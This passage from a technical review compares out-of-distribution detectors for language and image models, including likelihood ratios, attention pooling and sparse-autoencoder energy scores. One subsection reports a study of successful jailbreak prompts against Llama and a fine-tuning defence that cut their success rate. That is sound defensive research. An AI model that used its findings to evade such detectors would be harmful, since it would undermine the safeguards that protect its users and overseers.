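| Ordinary outlier exposure | Yes | Yes | 0.816 | 62% |
| Two subspaces, full method | Yes | Yes | 0.911 | 36% |

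(Kernel PCA measures reconstruction error after a non-linear transformation of the features.) With the network frozen, the two trained subspaces had almost the same AUROC as Mahalanobis++, which needs no outliers. Most of the benefit of the outliers appeared only after retraining changed the features. Contrasting two subspaces added relatively little, since a version with only the familiar subspace reached an AUROC of 0.906.

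Training helped most with images close to the familiar ones. The full method had an AUROC of 0.885 on near-OOD collections, against 0.815 for Mahalanobis++, but was slightly behind on far-OOD collections, at 0.936 against 0.948. It also did worse when the example outliers were too similar to the familiar images. When Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet categories as familiar and 800 others as example outliers, the method's AUROC was 0.808, below the 0.858 of ordinary outlier exposure, although it missed fewer OOD images at the 5% threshold.

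For a language model, the full method would require outlier texts and retraining the model. Retraining changes the activations, so any other test that relies on them would need a new reference basis. The frozen version trains only two small matrices and can't change the model's answers, but it still needs outlier texts.

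## How well does the test recognise unfamiliar text?

Scores computed from a language model's activations can separate two very different collections of text almost perfectly, but they are noticeably worse at detecting unfamiliar requests that resemble familiar ones. Most of this evidence concerns Mahalanobis distance and newer scores, so applying it to reconstruction error takes some guesswork.

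### What the benchmarks change

Researchers call a change of topic or intent a semantic shift, and a change of style, language or format a covariate shift. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) call an out-of-distribution dataset "near" if only the meaning shifts and "far" if the domain shifts as well.

CLINC150, a common near benchmark, consists of short requests to a virtual assistant, sorted into 150 intents, plus requests that fit none of them. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) makes it harder by using only the banking requests and treating half of their intents as familiar. A request to make a transfer might then count as familiar and a question about an account balance as unfamiliar. Both are short everyday sentences about a bank account, so their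 style does little to distinguish them.

In one far out-of-distribution benchmark, the familiar text is SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews. The unfamiliar texts come from other collections, so topic, vocabulary, length and purpose can all change at once. A high AUROC shows that a detector can separate the collections, but not which of these differences it uses.

Tests that change a text's form but keep its content are harder to find. Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, for a novelty score that uses sentence embeddings, vectors that each summarise a whole sentence. Their reference is about 57,000 English books from Project Gutenberg, and they compare translations of those books with recent books that are not in the reference. A detector of new content should flag only the recent books, but reconstruction error with an English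 reference basis might well flag the translations too.

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | What mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 requests with known intents | Requests with other intents | Intent |
| SST film reviews | Other text collections | Topic, style, length and format together |
| BBC news articles | CNN and Daily Mail articles | Publisher and house style |
| BBC news articles | Casual chat dialogues | Format and topic |
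| English books | Translations of the same books | Language |

### Results on older models

The first strong results came from fine-tuned models, meaning models trained further on the familiar task. Podolskiy and colleagues applied Mahalanobis distance to a fine-tuned transformer in 2021. Zhang and colleagues reran the method on CLINC150 and got an AUROC of 0.982. The method needs an intent label for every familiar request, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that CLINC150's 150 labelled intents gave it an unusual amount of information.

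Models did not need fine-tuning to do well on far benchmarks, where the unfamiliar text is very different from the familiar text. In 2023 Uppaal and colleagues reported an AUROC of 1.000 for RoBERTa, a pretrained encoder, without fine-tuning. The familiar text was posts from online newsgroups, and the unfamiliar text was film reviews.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in LLaMA, a family of text generators from 2023. They applied Mahalanobis distance to the last token's activation in models that had not been fine-tuned. "Missed" is the share of unfamiliar texts that the test accepts as familiar when it wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones.

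| Familiar text | AUROC, 7B model | Missed, 7B | AUROC, 65B model | Missed, 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (far) | 0.991 | 0% | 0.991 | 1% |
| Newsgroup posts (far) | 0.997 | 0% | 1.000 | 0% |
| Banking intents (near) | 0.896 | 57% | 0.951 | 26% |
| Travel intents (near) | 0.895 | 68% | 0.959 | 18% |

The 7B model missed more than half of the unfamiliar banking requests, even though its AUROC was almost 0.9. The 65B model did much better, but the 30B model scored slightly below the 13B model on banking. Scores based on the model's output probabilities were far worse. On newsgroup posts, the 7B model's highest category probability gave an AUROC of 0.441, which is below chance.

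### Likelihood ratios

A language model assigns a probability to every text, but low probability can be a poor test of unfamiliarity. Zhang and colleagues tried this test with Llama 2, fine-tuned on newsgroup posts, and got an AUROC of 0.008 against film reviews, because the model assigned almost every unfamiliar review a higher probability than the familiar posts.

Differences in length can make an unfamiliar text look more probable than a familiar one. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks with every token. Suppose a familiar post has 300 tokens with a log-probability of −2 each, and an unfamiliar review has 20 tokens at −4 each. The totals are −600 and −80, so the review has a far higher probability even though the model predicts each of its tokens worse.

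Their remedy is to compare the fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. The score is

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x),

and a high value suggests that x is out of distribution relative to the fine-tuning data. If the base model gives the post −3 per token and the review −3.5, the logarithm of S is −900 + 600 = −300 for the post and −70 + 80 = 10 for the review. The ranking is now correct. In the experiment, the AUROC rose from 0.008 to 1.000.

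The ratio still depends on length. A familiar post of only 20 tokens would have a log ratio of −20, much closer to the review's 10. Because the familiar posts are long, the difference in length now helps the test separate them from the reviews. The AUROC of 0.008 also shows that this pair of collections is easy to separate, because flagging the *most* probable texts would have scored 0.992. Near-perfect results on this pair, including RoBERTa's, are therefore weak evidence that a detector recognises topics. Length explains less of the result when long film reviews from IMDB replace the short ones. Raw probability then scores 0.755, and the ratio still scores 1.000.

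On CLINC150, where all texts are short, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.821 to 0.917. On text messages, with ordinary messages as familiar and spam as unfamiliar, it lowered the AUROC from 0.960 with raw probability to 0.866. Spammers often misspell words on purpose to get past filters. The base model also assigns these spellings low probability, so dividing by its probability cancels much of the signal. The ratio detects content that is unusual for the domain but tends to miss form that is unusual for any text.

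Short questions were also a problem. For a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics, with yes/no questions as the unfamiliar input, the ratio computed on the question scored 0.130. When Zhang and colleagues let the model answer first and computed the ratio for the answer given the question, the score was 0.751. For a legal model, the ratio for the answer given the question scored 0.131 on the same questions, while the ratio for the answer alone scored 0.888. An engineer would need unfamiliar examples to know which version to use.

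### ReSCOPED and Mahalanobis distance

Two 2026 studies go back to activations and use no labels. The first, *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, introduces a score called ReSCOPED and compares it with Mahalanobis distance on the same activations, averaged over each text's tokens.

ReSCOPED starts by training a small diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, on familiar activations. At any point z, this network estimates a vector s that points towards regions where familiar activations are more common. (Formally, s is the gradient of the log-density.) The score divides the squared length of s by κ, which measures how sharply s changes around the point:

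T = ‖s‖² / κ, where κ = −tr(∇s).

If familiar activations followed a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, s would be −z and κ would be d, so T would be ‖z‖²/d. In high dimensions, nearly all points from this distribution have a squared length close to d, so their T is close to 1. The mean, where T = 0, has the highest probability density, but almost no activations would lie near it. ReSCOPED therefore flags values of T that are rare among familiar texts, whether high or low, while reconstruction error can only flag high values.

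When the directions have unequal variances λᵢ but the data are still normal and centred, the formula becomes

T = (Σ zᵢ²/λᵢ²) / (Σ 1/λᵢ).

Mahalanobis distance weights each squared coordinate by 1/λᵢ, so ReSCOPED puts even more emphasis on directions in which familiar text hardly varies. A network is trained because real activations aren't normally distributed and can form clusters.

The experimenters chose the noise level using a pair of image collections and used the same level for text, so no unfamiliar text influenced the setting. They tested BERT, an encoder from 2018, and three sizes of Qwen3, all without fine-tuning. The table gives the AUROCs.

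| Model | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

On BERT, ReSCOPED is slightly better than Mahalanobis distance at recognising unfamiliar intents and much worse at recognising text from unfamiliar collections. The study's explanation is that a weaker model organises its activations only partly, so one kind of detector may pick up a difference that the other misses. Known intents probably form many clusters, and an unfamiliar intent can fall into a gap between them, which ReSCOPED can detect and Mahalanobis distance can't. Texts from another collection may lie far outside the region of familiar activations. Mahalanobis distance keeps growing there, but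 the diffusion network wasn't trained on such points, so its estimates may be unreliable. The experiments don't test this explanation directly, and ReSCOPED's lead of 0.024 on CLINC150 is reported without error bars.

With Qwen3-4B, the two scores are within 0.003 of each other on both benchmarks, which suggests that the choice of detector matters less with a better model. However, better models don't help equally on every benchmark. Mahalanobis distance improved from 0.791 with BERT to 0.903 with Qwen3-4B on CLINC150, but on SST it still scored best with BERT.

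Even a score of 0.903 leaves many errors. For Qwen3-4B with Mahalanobis distance, the area under the precision-recall curve for unfamiliar requests was 0.683. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are unfamiliar, so an operator who wanted to catch most unfamiliar requests would also get many false alarms.

ReSCOPED can also score a prompt as it comes in, by averaging the activations of all tokens so far. Early scores are unstable because they are based on only a few tokens.

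### What averaging over tokens loses

*AP-OOD*, the other 2026 study, starts from the observation that two texts with very different tokens can have the same average. Suppose each familiar text has one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), while each unfamiliar text has tokens at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both averages are (0, 0), so no score computed from the averages can separate familiar texts from unfamiliar ones, whether it is Mahalanobis distance, ReSCOPED or reconstruction error.

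Attention pooling fixes this by replacing the plain average with a weighted one. The detector learns a direction w and gives each token activation z a weight proportional to exp(β w·z), so tokens whose activations point along w count for more. The constant β sets how strongly the weights favour them.

With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the products w·z for the familiar tokens are 2 and −2, and their weights are 0.982 and 0.018, so the weighted average is about 1.93. Both unfamiliar tokens have a product of 0, so their weighted average is 0. The detector computes the usual value by pooling the whole reference corpus in the same way, which here also gives 1.93. The squared difference from the usual value is 0 for a familiar text and about 3.7 for an unfamiliar one.

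AP-OOD learns many such directions from familiar text and adds up the squared differences. Training makes the differences small on familiar text, and a second term in the objective stops the directions from shrinking to zero. When β = 0, all tokens get equal weight. If there are also as many directions as dimensions, and the texts are of equal length, the formula reduces to Mahalanobis distance on token averages.

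#### Summarisation

The main test used PEGASUS, a 2020 summariser fine-tuned on BBC articles. These are the results for the input text, without outliers in training.

| Unfamiliar text | AUROC, Mahalanobis | Missed | AUROC, AP-OOD | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.690 | 92% | 0.975 | 13% |
| Newsroom (38 news publications) | 0.864 | 64% | 0.985 | 6% |
| Reddit posts | 0.986 | 2% | 0.999 | 0% |
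| Chat dialogues | 0.998 | 0.2% | 0.998 | 0% |
| Average | 0.884 | 40% | 0.989 | 5% |

Averaging did little harm when the format changed completely, as with dialogues, but it hid most of the difference between news publishers. A separate experiment suggests that most of the gain comes from the pooling itself. With the number of directions held fixed, raising β from 0 to 0.5 increased the average AUROC from 0.841 to 0.987.

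It is less clear what the detector responded to in the CNN articles. *AP-OOD* mentions an earlier finding that a summariser trained on BBC articles often responds to CNN articles with a copyright notice about images, which suggests that publishers' standard phrases affect these models. The detector can give most of its weight to a few tokens, so it might be picking up such phrases. However, when the researchers inspected the attention weights on some generated summaries, they found it hard to attribute the unfamiliarity to any small group of tokens.

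The researchers still needed outliers to choose the settings for the version that trains without them. They picked β and the number of directions by checking which values best separated BBC articles from general web text. The choice of β matters, since the AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail articles ranged from 0.978 at β = 0.25 to 0.843 at β = 2.

Adding 10,000 web texts to the training as example outliers cut the average miss rate to 0.1%. Web text happens to be a reasonable stand-in for articles, posts and dialogues, but *AP-OOD* warns that training on outliers unlike the inputs seen in use may put the boundary in the wrong place.

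#### Translation

AP-OOD gained much less on English-to-French translation. It raised the average AUROC from 0.710 to 0.748 when scoring the source sentences. It reached 0.774 when scoring the generated translations, but still missed 70% of the unfamiliar texts. The average for source sentences includes AUROCs of 0.956 for computing texts, 0.632 for legal texts and 0.564 for news articles from 2014. The near-chance result for news doesn't necessarily mean that the detector is bad, because the articles come from the same translation benchmark as the training data and may not be very unfamiliar.

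Perplexity, which measures how improbable the model rates its own output per token, reached 0.723 on translation but only 0.638 on summaries. The researchers attribute the difference to how many good outputs each task allows. Because a sentence has few good translations, high perplexity suggests that the sentence is unusual. Summaries have high perplexity even when the article is familiar, because there are many good ways to summarise it.

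#### A text generator

PEGASUS and the translator process the input in a separate encoder, whereas chatbots use decoder-only models, which process the prompt and the answer in the same stack of layers. *AP-OOD* includes one small test on a decoder-only model, Pythia-160M from 2023, with the model's own training corpus as the reference.

| Unfamiliar text | Perplexity | Mahalanobis | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
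| 4chan posts | 0.651 | 0.353 | 0.880 |
| Company annual reports | 0.483 | 0.547 | 0.681 |
| Articles about long Covid | 0.895 | 0.755 | 0.918 |
| Clinical notes | 0.859 | 0.757 | 0.864 |
| Twitter posts | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.991 |
| Average | 0.776 | 0.678 | 0.867 |

The training corpus is a much harder reference than BBC news because it is so broad. Against this corpus, Mahalanobis distance on averaged activations did worse than perplexity and scored 4chan posts as more familiar than the corpus itself. AP-OOD had the best average score, but it missed 88% of the 4chan posts at a false-alarm rate of 5%, despite its AUROC of 0.880.

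### What this implies for reconstruction error

None of these comparisons includes PCA reconstruction error. Direct tests of it on decoder-only models seem to be rare, and the closest work uses other methods. *Conversational Context Classification* (2026) fits a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around familiar points, to the activations of large language models and compares layers. *SCOPE* applies PCA to last-token activations, but only for visualisation.

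In those plots, broad shifts separate clearly along the first two principal directions, while closely related intents stay mixed together. The plots don't show what a reference basis would fail to reconstruct. If the PCA included the unfamiliar texts, the difference between them and the familiar texts would add variance and could become one of the leading directions. A basis fitted only to familiar text might leave that direction in the residual.

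Among the baselines for frozen BERT on CLINC150, plain Euclidean distance scored 0.553, barely above chance, and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.767. (This version of Mahalanobis distance differs from the one in the table of BERT and Qwen3 results.) Euclidean distance gives every direction the same weight, so the directions with the most variance dominate it. Correcting for variance evidently matters when the unfamiliar requests resemble the familiar ones. Reconstruction error makes a cruder correction by ignoring the first k directions and weighting the rest equally, so it might achieve some of the same improvement. There was less room for improvement on SST, where Euclidean distance already scored 0.901.

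Results on images suggest that reconstruction error will do better on far benchmarks than on near ones. Zöngür and colleagues isolated low-influence directions, which partly overlap with the ones PCA leaves out. These directions were most useful under large shifts and could interfere with other scores under small ones. The test will therefore probably flag a contract pasted into a banking chatbot, but it is less likely to flag a question about a banking service that the reference corpus doesn't cover.

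A small experiment would largely settle whether the signal that marks a request as unfamiliar lies inside or outside the basis. An engineer could take the averaged Qwen3-4B activations for CLINC150, fit a basis to the familiar requests, and compute the AUROC separately for reconstruction error and for Hotelling's T², which measures only the part of an activation inside the basis. If reconstruction error scored close to 0.9, the signal would lie mostly outside the basis. If it stayed near 0.6 while T² reached 0.9, unfamiliar intents would be a case of in-span novelty, and the plain test would be unsuitable for detecting them.

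### Ruling out other explanations

#### Text length

If the test averages activations over tokens, a difference in text length alone can produce a high AUROC. Suppose the parts of token activations outside the basis vary independently around zero, each with an expected squared length of 0.5. The average of n tokens then has an expected squared length of 0.5/n, which is 0.0025 for a 200-token text and 0.025 for a 20-token text. The shorter text would score ten times as high on average, whatever it was about. Real tokens are correlated, so the ratio would be smaller, but short texts would still tend to score higher. If the test uses the highest token score instead, long texts tend to score higher.

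Activations can also encode a text's length. *On Length Divergence Bias in Textual Matching Models* (2021) trained a classifier to predict this length from a model's internal representation of the text. The classifier did far better on two of the trained models than on the same models with random weights, and the difference was smaller for BERT. These are old models built to compare pairs of texts, and the result shows only that length information is available to a detector.

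The simplest control is to use the token count as the score and report its AUROC. If length alone reaches 0.95, a detector's 0.97 on the same texts is not very impressive. The translation study *Wat zei je?* (2020) ran a check of this kind on an uncertainty score. Rejecting sentences by length left worse translations than rejecting them at random.

*Wat zei je?* also compared uncertainty across sentence lengths, using Dutch as the unfamiliar input. Average uncertainty was about 4,800 for Dutch sentences of up to ten words and about 7,000 for those over 50 words, so length affected the result. But the shortest Dutch sentences still averaged well above the longest familiar ones, which averaged about 2,700, and length can't explain that difference.

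A stricter control pairs every unfamiliar text with a familiar text that has the same number of tokens. Cutting all texts to the same number of tokens also works, but it discards content. If the AUROC drops sharply after matching, the original figure mostly reflected length.

#### Prompt template

Benchmarks often come with their own formatting. If the familiar texts have a chat template and the unfamiliar ones don't, the test may only be detecting the template. One remedy is to put every text in the same template. Liu and colleagues, for example, describe one that labels each sentence as an input and ends with a marker for the output.

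Putting every text in the same wrapper doesn't remove formatting inside the texts, such as headings or bullet points. To measure the effect of this formatting, an engineer can put both familiar and unfamiliar content into both the old format and a new one. Suppose the average relative errors are as follows.

| | Old format | New format |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar content | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Unfamiliar content | 0.33 | 0.45 |

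Changing content and format together raises the reconstruction error from 0.30 to 0.45. Format accounts for 0.12 of that increase and content for 0.03, so a benchmark that changes both at once would overstate how well the test detects new content.

#### Tokenisation

A tokeniser may keep a common English word whole and split a rare name, a misspelling or a foreign word into several pieces. Two texts with the same number of words can therefore have very different numbers of tokens, so an engineer should match them by token count.

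Texts with matching counts can still differ in which tokens they contain. One can check for this by running the same test on the vectors that enter the first layer, before the model has combined information across tokens. In models that add no position information at this point, the average of these vectors depends only on which tokens the text contains and how often. If the test gives an AUROC of 0.94 on that average and 0.95 on a middle layer, vocabulary is enough to explain nearly the whole result. The test may still be useful, since new topics bring new words, but this result would not show that it can recognise a new intent expressed in familiar words.

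#### Vector length

As with the image classifiers, a difference in vector length can be mistaken for novelty or can hide it. Liu and colleagues' results allow a partial check because they also tried cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between vectors. For the 7B model, cosine distance scored 0.891 on banking intents and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.896. The two were equally close on both far benchmarks, so vector length was evidently not needed for those results.

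In a more direct check, *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) scaled every feature vector from image classifiers to length one and then projected it onto the low-variance directions. The lengths of these projections still differed between familiar and OOD images, so in that setting the residual reflected more than overall vector length.

An engineer can check how much the test depends on vector length in a language model by reporting the AUROC of ‖x‖ alone and rerunning the test on activation vectors scaled to length one. If the test's AUROC falls close to 0.5 after scaling, the original score mostly measured vector length.

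## Does a sparse autoencoder make a better reference than a linear basis?

A linear basis reconstructs every activation in its span, including unfamiliar ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can catch some of those unfamiliar activations because it reconstructs only certain combinations of directions. Tests on language models and image classifiers suggest that SAEs can help detect unfamiliar inputs, but the clearest results come from checking which dictionary entries an input activates. None of these tests measured how well the SAE's reconstruction error works by itself or compared it with PCA's.

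### Why an SAE can fail inside the span

An SAE rebuilds an activation x in two steps:

z = ReLU(Wx + b), then x̂ = Dz.

The encoder computes one number per dictionary entry, and ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero. The decoder adds up the entries, which are the columns of D, with those numbers as weights. A common training objective is to minimise

‖x − Dz‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …),

where the λ term penalises weight, so most entries stay at zero.

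Suppose the dictionary has two entries, (1, 0) and (0, 1). A linear basis with these two directions has zero error everywhere in the plane. The SAE's weights can't be negative, so it can rebuild (3, 4) but not (−3, −4). Its best reconstruction of (−3, −4) sets both weights to zero, which gives a squared error of 25. If the training text had produced such points, the SAE would probably have learned separate entries for the negative directions.

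A limit on the number of active entries has a similar effect. With one entry along each of three axes and at most two active at a time, the closest reconstruction of (3, 4, 5) is (0, 4, 5), which has a squared error of 9 even though the three entries span the whole space.

An SAE's error can reveal unusual combinations of directions, but not unusually large activations along a familiar combination. For example, the point (300, 400, 0) uses the same two entries as (3, 4, 0), with weights 100 times larger, so it can still have zero error.

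Some SAEs use a fixed number of active entries for every activation, so a hard input can only show up as a larger error. In an SAE trained with the λ penalty, it can also show up as more active entries. *At the Edge of Understanding* uses only the second kind, because it treats the active entries as a second signal.

The two signals aren't independent. If the entries are perpendicular and an activation contains an amount mᵢ of entry i, minimising (mᵢ − zᵢ)² + λzᵢ gives zᵢ = mᵢ − λ/2. Each active coefficient is too small by λ/2, so n active entries produce an error of nλ²/4 even if the dictionary can describe the activation perfectly. With λ = 2, ten active entries give an error of 10 and thirty give 30. An input could get a high error just because it contains many familiar features.

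### The energy score

*At the Edge of Understanding* combines both signals in what it calls the energy score:

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ).

Here, s is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which entry i is active. With natural logarithms, the formula multiplies an entry active 1% of the time by 4.6 and one active 0.01% of the time by 9.2. An entry active half the time contributes nothing, and one active more often lowers the score.

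The second term depends on both how many entries are active and how strongly, so one rare entry at strength 4 adds as much as four equally rare entries at strength 1. Both terms also tend to grow with the length of the activation, so the score has the same weakness as plain reconstruction error when familiar vectors are longer than unfamiliar ones.

It is unclear how much each term contributes to the energy. Under the printed formula, the error term equals 1 for the median training example, but the study reports a mean energy of 527.9 on clean text. If the formula is right, nearly all of that energy must come from the rarity term, unless a few enormous errors raised the average. But the paper describes the two terms as similar in scale, so the actual calculation may have differed from the formula.

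### Typos in a model that had never seen any

The study's most controlled test uses the small character-level model trained on typo-free stories. The model has 25 million parameters and eight layers, and the experimenters trained an SAE on each layer. To corrupt a word, they swapped two neighbouring letters, replaced a letter with one from a nearby key, or changed the capitalisation.

These changes preserve the length of each word, and each token is one character, so the clean and corrupted texts have the same number of tokens. Differences in text length or in how the tokeniser splits words therefore cannot explain the result.

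A text with a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more distinct entries at layer 6 than its clean version. Putting typos in half the words raised the mean energy from 527.9 to 568.7. It was also higher for other kinds of writing, at 558.0 for modern poetry and 600.4 for Shakespeare, but those texts differ from simple stories in far more than style.

Appendix A.11 compares energy with Mahalanobis distance and with entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model's predictions are. The table gives the AUROC for telling clean texts from corrupted ones.

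| Words with typos | Energy | Mahalanobis | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.815 | 0.762 | 0.573 |
| 80% | 0.999 | 0.982 | 0.784 |

Appendix A.10 gives detection rates for the 80% case only. With the threshold two standard deviations above the clean mean, the test caught 99.8% of corrupted texts and wrongly flagged 2.3% of clean ones. At three standard deviations, it caught 88.6% and wrongly flagged 0.2%. These are excellent results, but on a very large shift. The 20% case is more informative. In that case, energy outperforms Mahalanobis distance by about 0.05, reported without error bars.

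*At the Edge of Understanding* also argues that energy measures something distinct from Mahalanobis distance and entropy, because its correlations with them were below 0.09 in absolute value. The correlations were that low only at 20% typos. At 80%, they were 0.66 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.43 with entropy.

The higher figures don't show that the scores measure the same thing either. Two scores that both separate clean from corrupted text well will correlate across the mixed set even if they are unrelated within each group. With equal numbers of clean and corrupted texts and normally distributed scores, the AUROCs at 80% would alone produce a correlation of about 0.75 between energy and Mahalanobis distance.

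Energy was also better for choosing training examples. The experimenters sorted corrupted samples into ten groups by score and fine-tuned the small model on each group separately. When 80% of words had typos, the best energy group gave a loss 3.2% lower than the lowest-energy group. The best improvement was 1.9% with Mahalanobis distance and 0.3% with entropy. A high energy score therefore seems to mark samples the model can still learn from.

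The study reports that reconstruction error rose on Shakespeare and poetry, but it gives no detection rates or AUROC for that error alone. Its detection results use the combined score or, in the jailbreak experiment, the number of active entries. A fair test would score the same texts separately by PCA error, SAE error, the number of active entries and the rarity term.

### The same score on Llama

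The Llama 3.1 8B experiment used an existing SAE for layer 19 with 65,536 entries. The mean energy of the stories rose from 771.8 to 858.9 when 80% of words had typos. This was a larger rise than in the small model with typos in 50% of words, but the scores of clean and corrupted texts overlapped more.

The paper's explanation is that Llama saw many typos in pretraining. The SAE's training text may also matter. It came from a collection of chatbot conversations, so even the clean children's stories were out of distribution for the SAE.

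The study next added typos to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. With typos in 5% of words, Llama's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini (2024) fell from 82.1% to 74.9%, and that of GPT-5-thinking-nano (2025) fell from 91.3% to 86.5%. Llama activated more entries as the number of typos increased.

Accuracy fell less on a second version of the exam, designed to keep its questions out of training data. With typos in 75% of words, Llama's accuracy fell from 53.7% to 46.3%, about half the drop on the original exam with typos in 5% of words. Some of the original drop may therefore have come from typos disrupting Llama's recall of memorised questions. In both versions, the typos could have raised the number of active entries and lowered accuracy independently, so the experiment doesn't show that Llama is more likely to get an individual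 question wrong when it has more active entries.

#### Successful jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it should refuse. The experimenters gave Llama 9,938 jailbreaks, and another model judged 4,571 of them successful. The experimenters then looked at the SAE entries active on the last token of each prompt.

Successful prompts activated an average of 10.2 of 100 selected entries, compared with 5.3 for failed prompts. A gap was expected because the experimenters had picked the 100 entries that correlated most strongly with success. Successful prompts also activated more entries overall, which is better evidence. A detector that used only the count correctly classified 67.4% of successful prompts and 68.0% of failed ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

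The experimenters then fine-tuned Llama so that the active entries on successful prompts moved towards the average for failed ones. On 1,988 new prompts, the success rate fell from 46% to 7%. Accuracy on MMLU fell by only 0.09 percentage points, and the model did not refuse harmless requests more often.

This is a strong practical result, but it doesn't show that jailbreaks work because they are unfamiliar. By layer 19 of 32, the last token's activation may already carry information about whether the model will refuse. If so, the average activation for failed prompts partly represents refusal, and moving other prompts' activations towards it would make the model refuse whether or not those prompts were out of distribution.

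A second repair used speech-recognition transcripts, which contain misspellings and wrongly split words. Training Llama to match the entries of the clean versions raised its exact-match accuracy on questions about the transcripts from 49.5% to 58.3%. Accuracy on clean passages also rose, from 60.0% to 67.9%. The gap between the two narrowed only from 10.5 to 9.6 points, so most of the benefit probably came from something other than undoing the shift.

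### Detectors that use only the active entries

Two other studies from 2026 don't use reconstruction error. Shaheen and Mendelson's scope detector instead looks at which SAE entries appear together in consecutive layers. It runs a text through Gemma 2, averages the SAE weights at each layer over all tokens, removes entries that are common in any text, and keeps only the identities of the ten strongest. It then counts how often entry i at one layer appears together with entry j at the next in in-scope texts.

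These counts give a probability for each pair, and the anomaly score is the average of −log p over all pairs in a new text. Suppose an entry for company takeovers is active at layer 16 in 200 in-scope texts. With ten active entries at the next layer, it takes part in 2,000 pairs. If 150 of those pairs involve an entry for financial results, that pair's probability is 0.075 and it contributes 2.6 to the average. A pair seen only once contributes 7.6. (This leaves out the small constant that the method adds to every count.)

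A simpler version that only checked whether the active entries at a layer had appeared in the in-scope texts had an average AUROC of 0.845. Checking transitions between pairs of entries from neighbouring layers raised it to 0.916, but checking sequences of three gave no further gain.

Shaheen and Mendelson compared their method with the likelihood ratio between a base model and a fine-tuned copy, and reported AUROCs on near-OOD benchmarks.

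| Benchmark | SAE, 2B model | SAE, 9B model | Likelihood ratio, 2B | Likelihood ratio, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News topics (average of four) | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| SNIPS requests | 0.970 | 0.900 | 0.975 | 0.980 |
| ROSTD requests | 0.953 | 0.945 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| CLINC150 requests | 0.739 | 0.836 | 0.866 | 0.849 |

The SAE method did much better than the likelihood ratio on news topics but worse on all three sets of requests. It also did worse on far benchmarks, with AUROCs between 0.917 and 0.988, while the likelihood ratio scored at least 0.994 on all of them. The SAE method's main advantage is that it needs no fine-tuned copy of the model.

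The clearest failure was on CLINC150. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute it to a dictionary too coarse for 150 narrow intents, so that different requests activate overlapping sets of entries. Mahalanobis distance on Qwen3-4B reached 0.903 on the same benchmark. The models differ, but the result gives little reason to think an SAE is the best way to recognise a new intent.

Some of the method's apparent mistakes were reasonable. When business news was the familiar topic, it accepted articles about Intel's profits and a computer maker's quarterly loss, which were labeled technology but belong to both topics.

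To check whether the SAE was necessary, Shaheen and Mendelson also applied a related version of the method to raw activations, keeping only which 32 entries of each vector were strongest. The AUROC on news topics was 0.753, against 0.912 with the SAE. But this treatment discards most of the information in a raw activation, so a comparison with PCA or Mahalanobis distance on the full vectors would be a better test.

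The other study, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026), covers image classifiers. Its method, SAID, trains an SAE on each of several layers. For a new image, it measures the cosine similarity between the SAE's weights z and the average weights of training images in the predicted category, then averages the similarities over the layers. SAID discards the decoder after training, so it doesn't compute a reconstruction for new images.

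On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, SAID averaged an AUROC of 0.924 across eight datasets with unfamiliar content, compared with 0.894 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.893 for ViM. On ResNet-50, its lead over ViM was smaller, at 0.896 to 0.893. SAID's advantage on the transformer was largest on textures and on datasets very unlike ImageNet, such as handwritten digits and medical images. On the hardest dataset, it only matched the best older method, at 0.726.

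SAID combines several layers, whereas many older detectors use only the last. When Karmacharya and colleagues added the intermediate layers to a nearest-neighbour detector, it improved more than SAID did, though SAID still scored higher overall. Part of SAID's advantage therefore comes from the additional layers rather than the SAE.

### Familiar text has predictable errors

Ordinary text can have a large SAE error for reasons unrelated to novelty. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict the error from the activation itself, using SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted linear predictors on 150,000 activations from general text and tested them on another 97,000.

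In most cases, a weighted sum of the activation's entries explained 70% to 95% of the variation in squared error. Predicting the whole error vector, including its direction, was harder, with 15% to 72% explained. For many SAEs, ranking ordinary activations by reconstruction error is therefore nearly the same as ranking them by their position along one fixed direction. If unfamiliar inputs also moved along that direction, an engineer could detect them with a single dot product instead of an SAE.

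Features missing from the SAE's dictionary could explain why a linear predictor can estimate its squared error from the activation. Suppose a missing feature is either absent or present at strength 3. It adds 0 or 9 to the squared error, which is three times its strength in both cases, so a linear predictor that can estimate the strength can also estimate the added error. Part of the error on ordinary text therefore probably comes from ordinary features that the SAE never learned.

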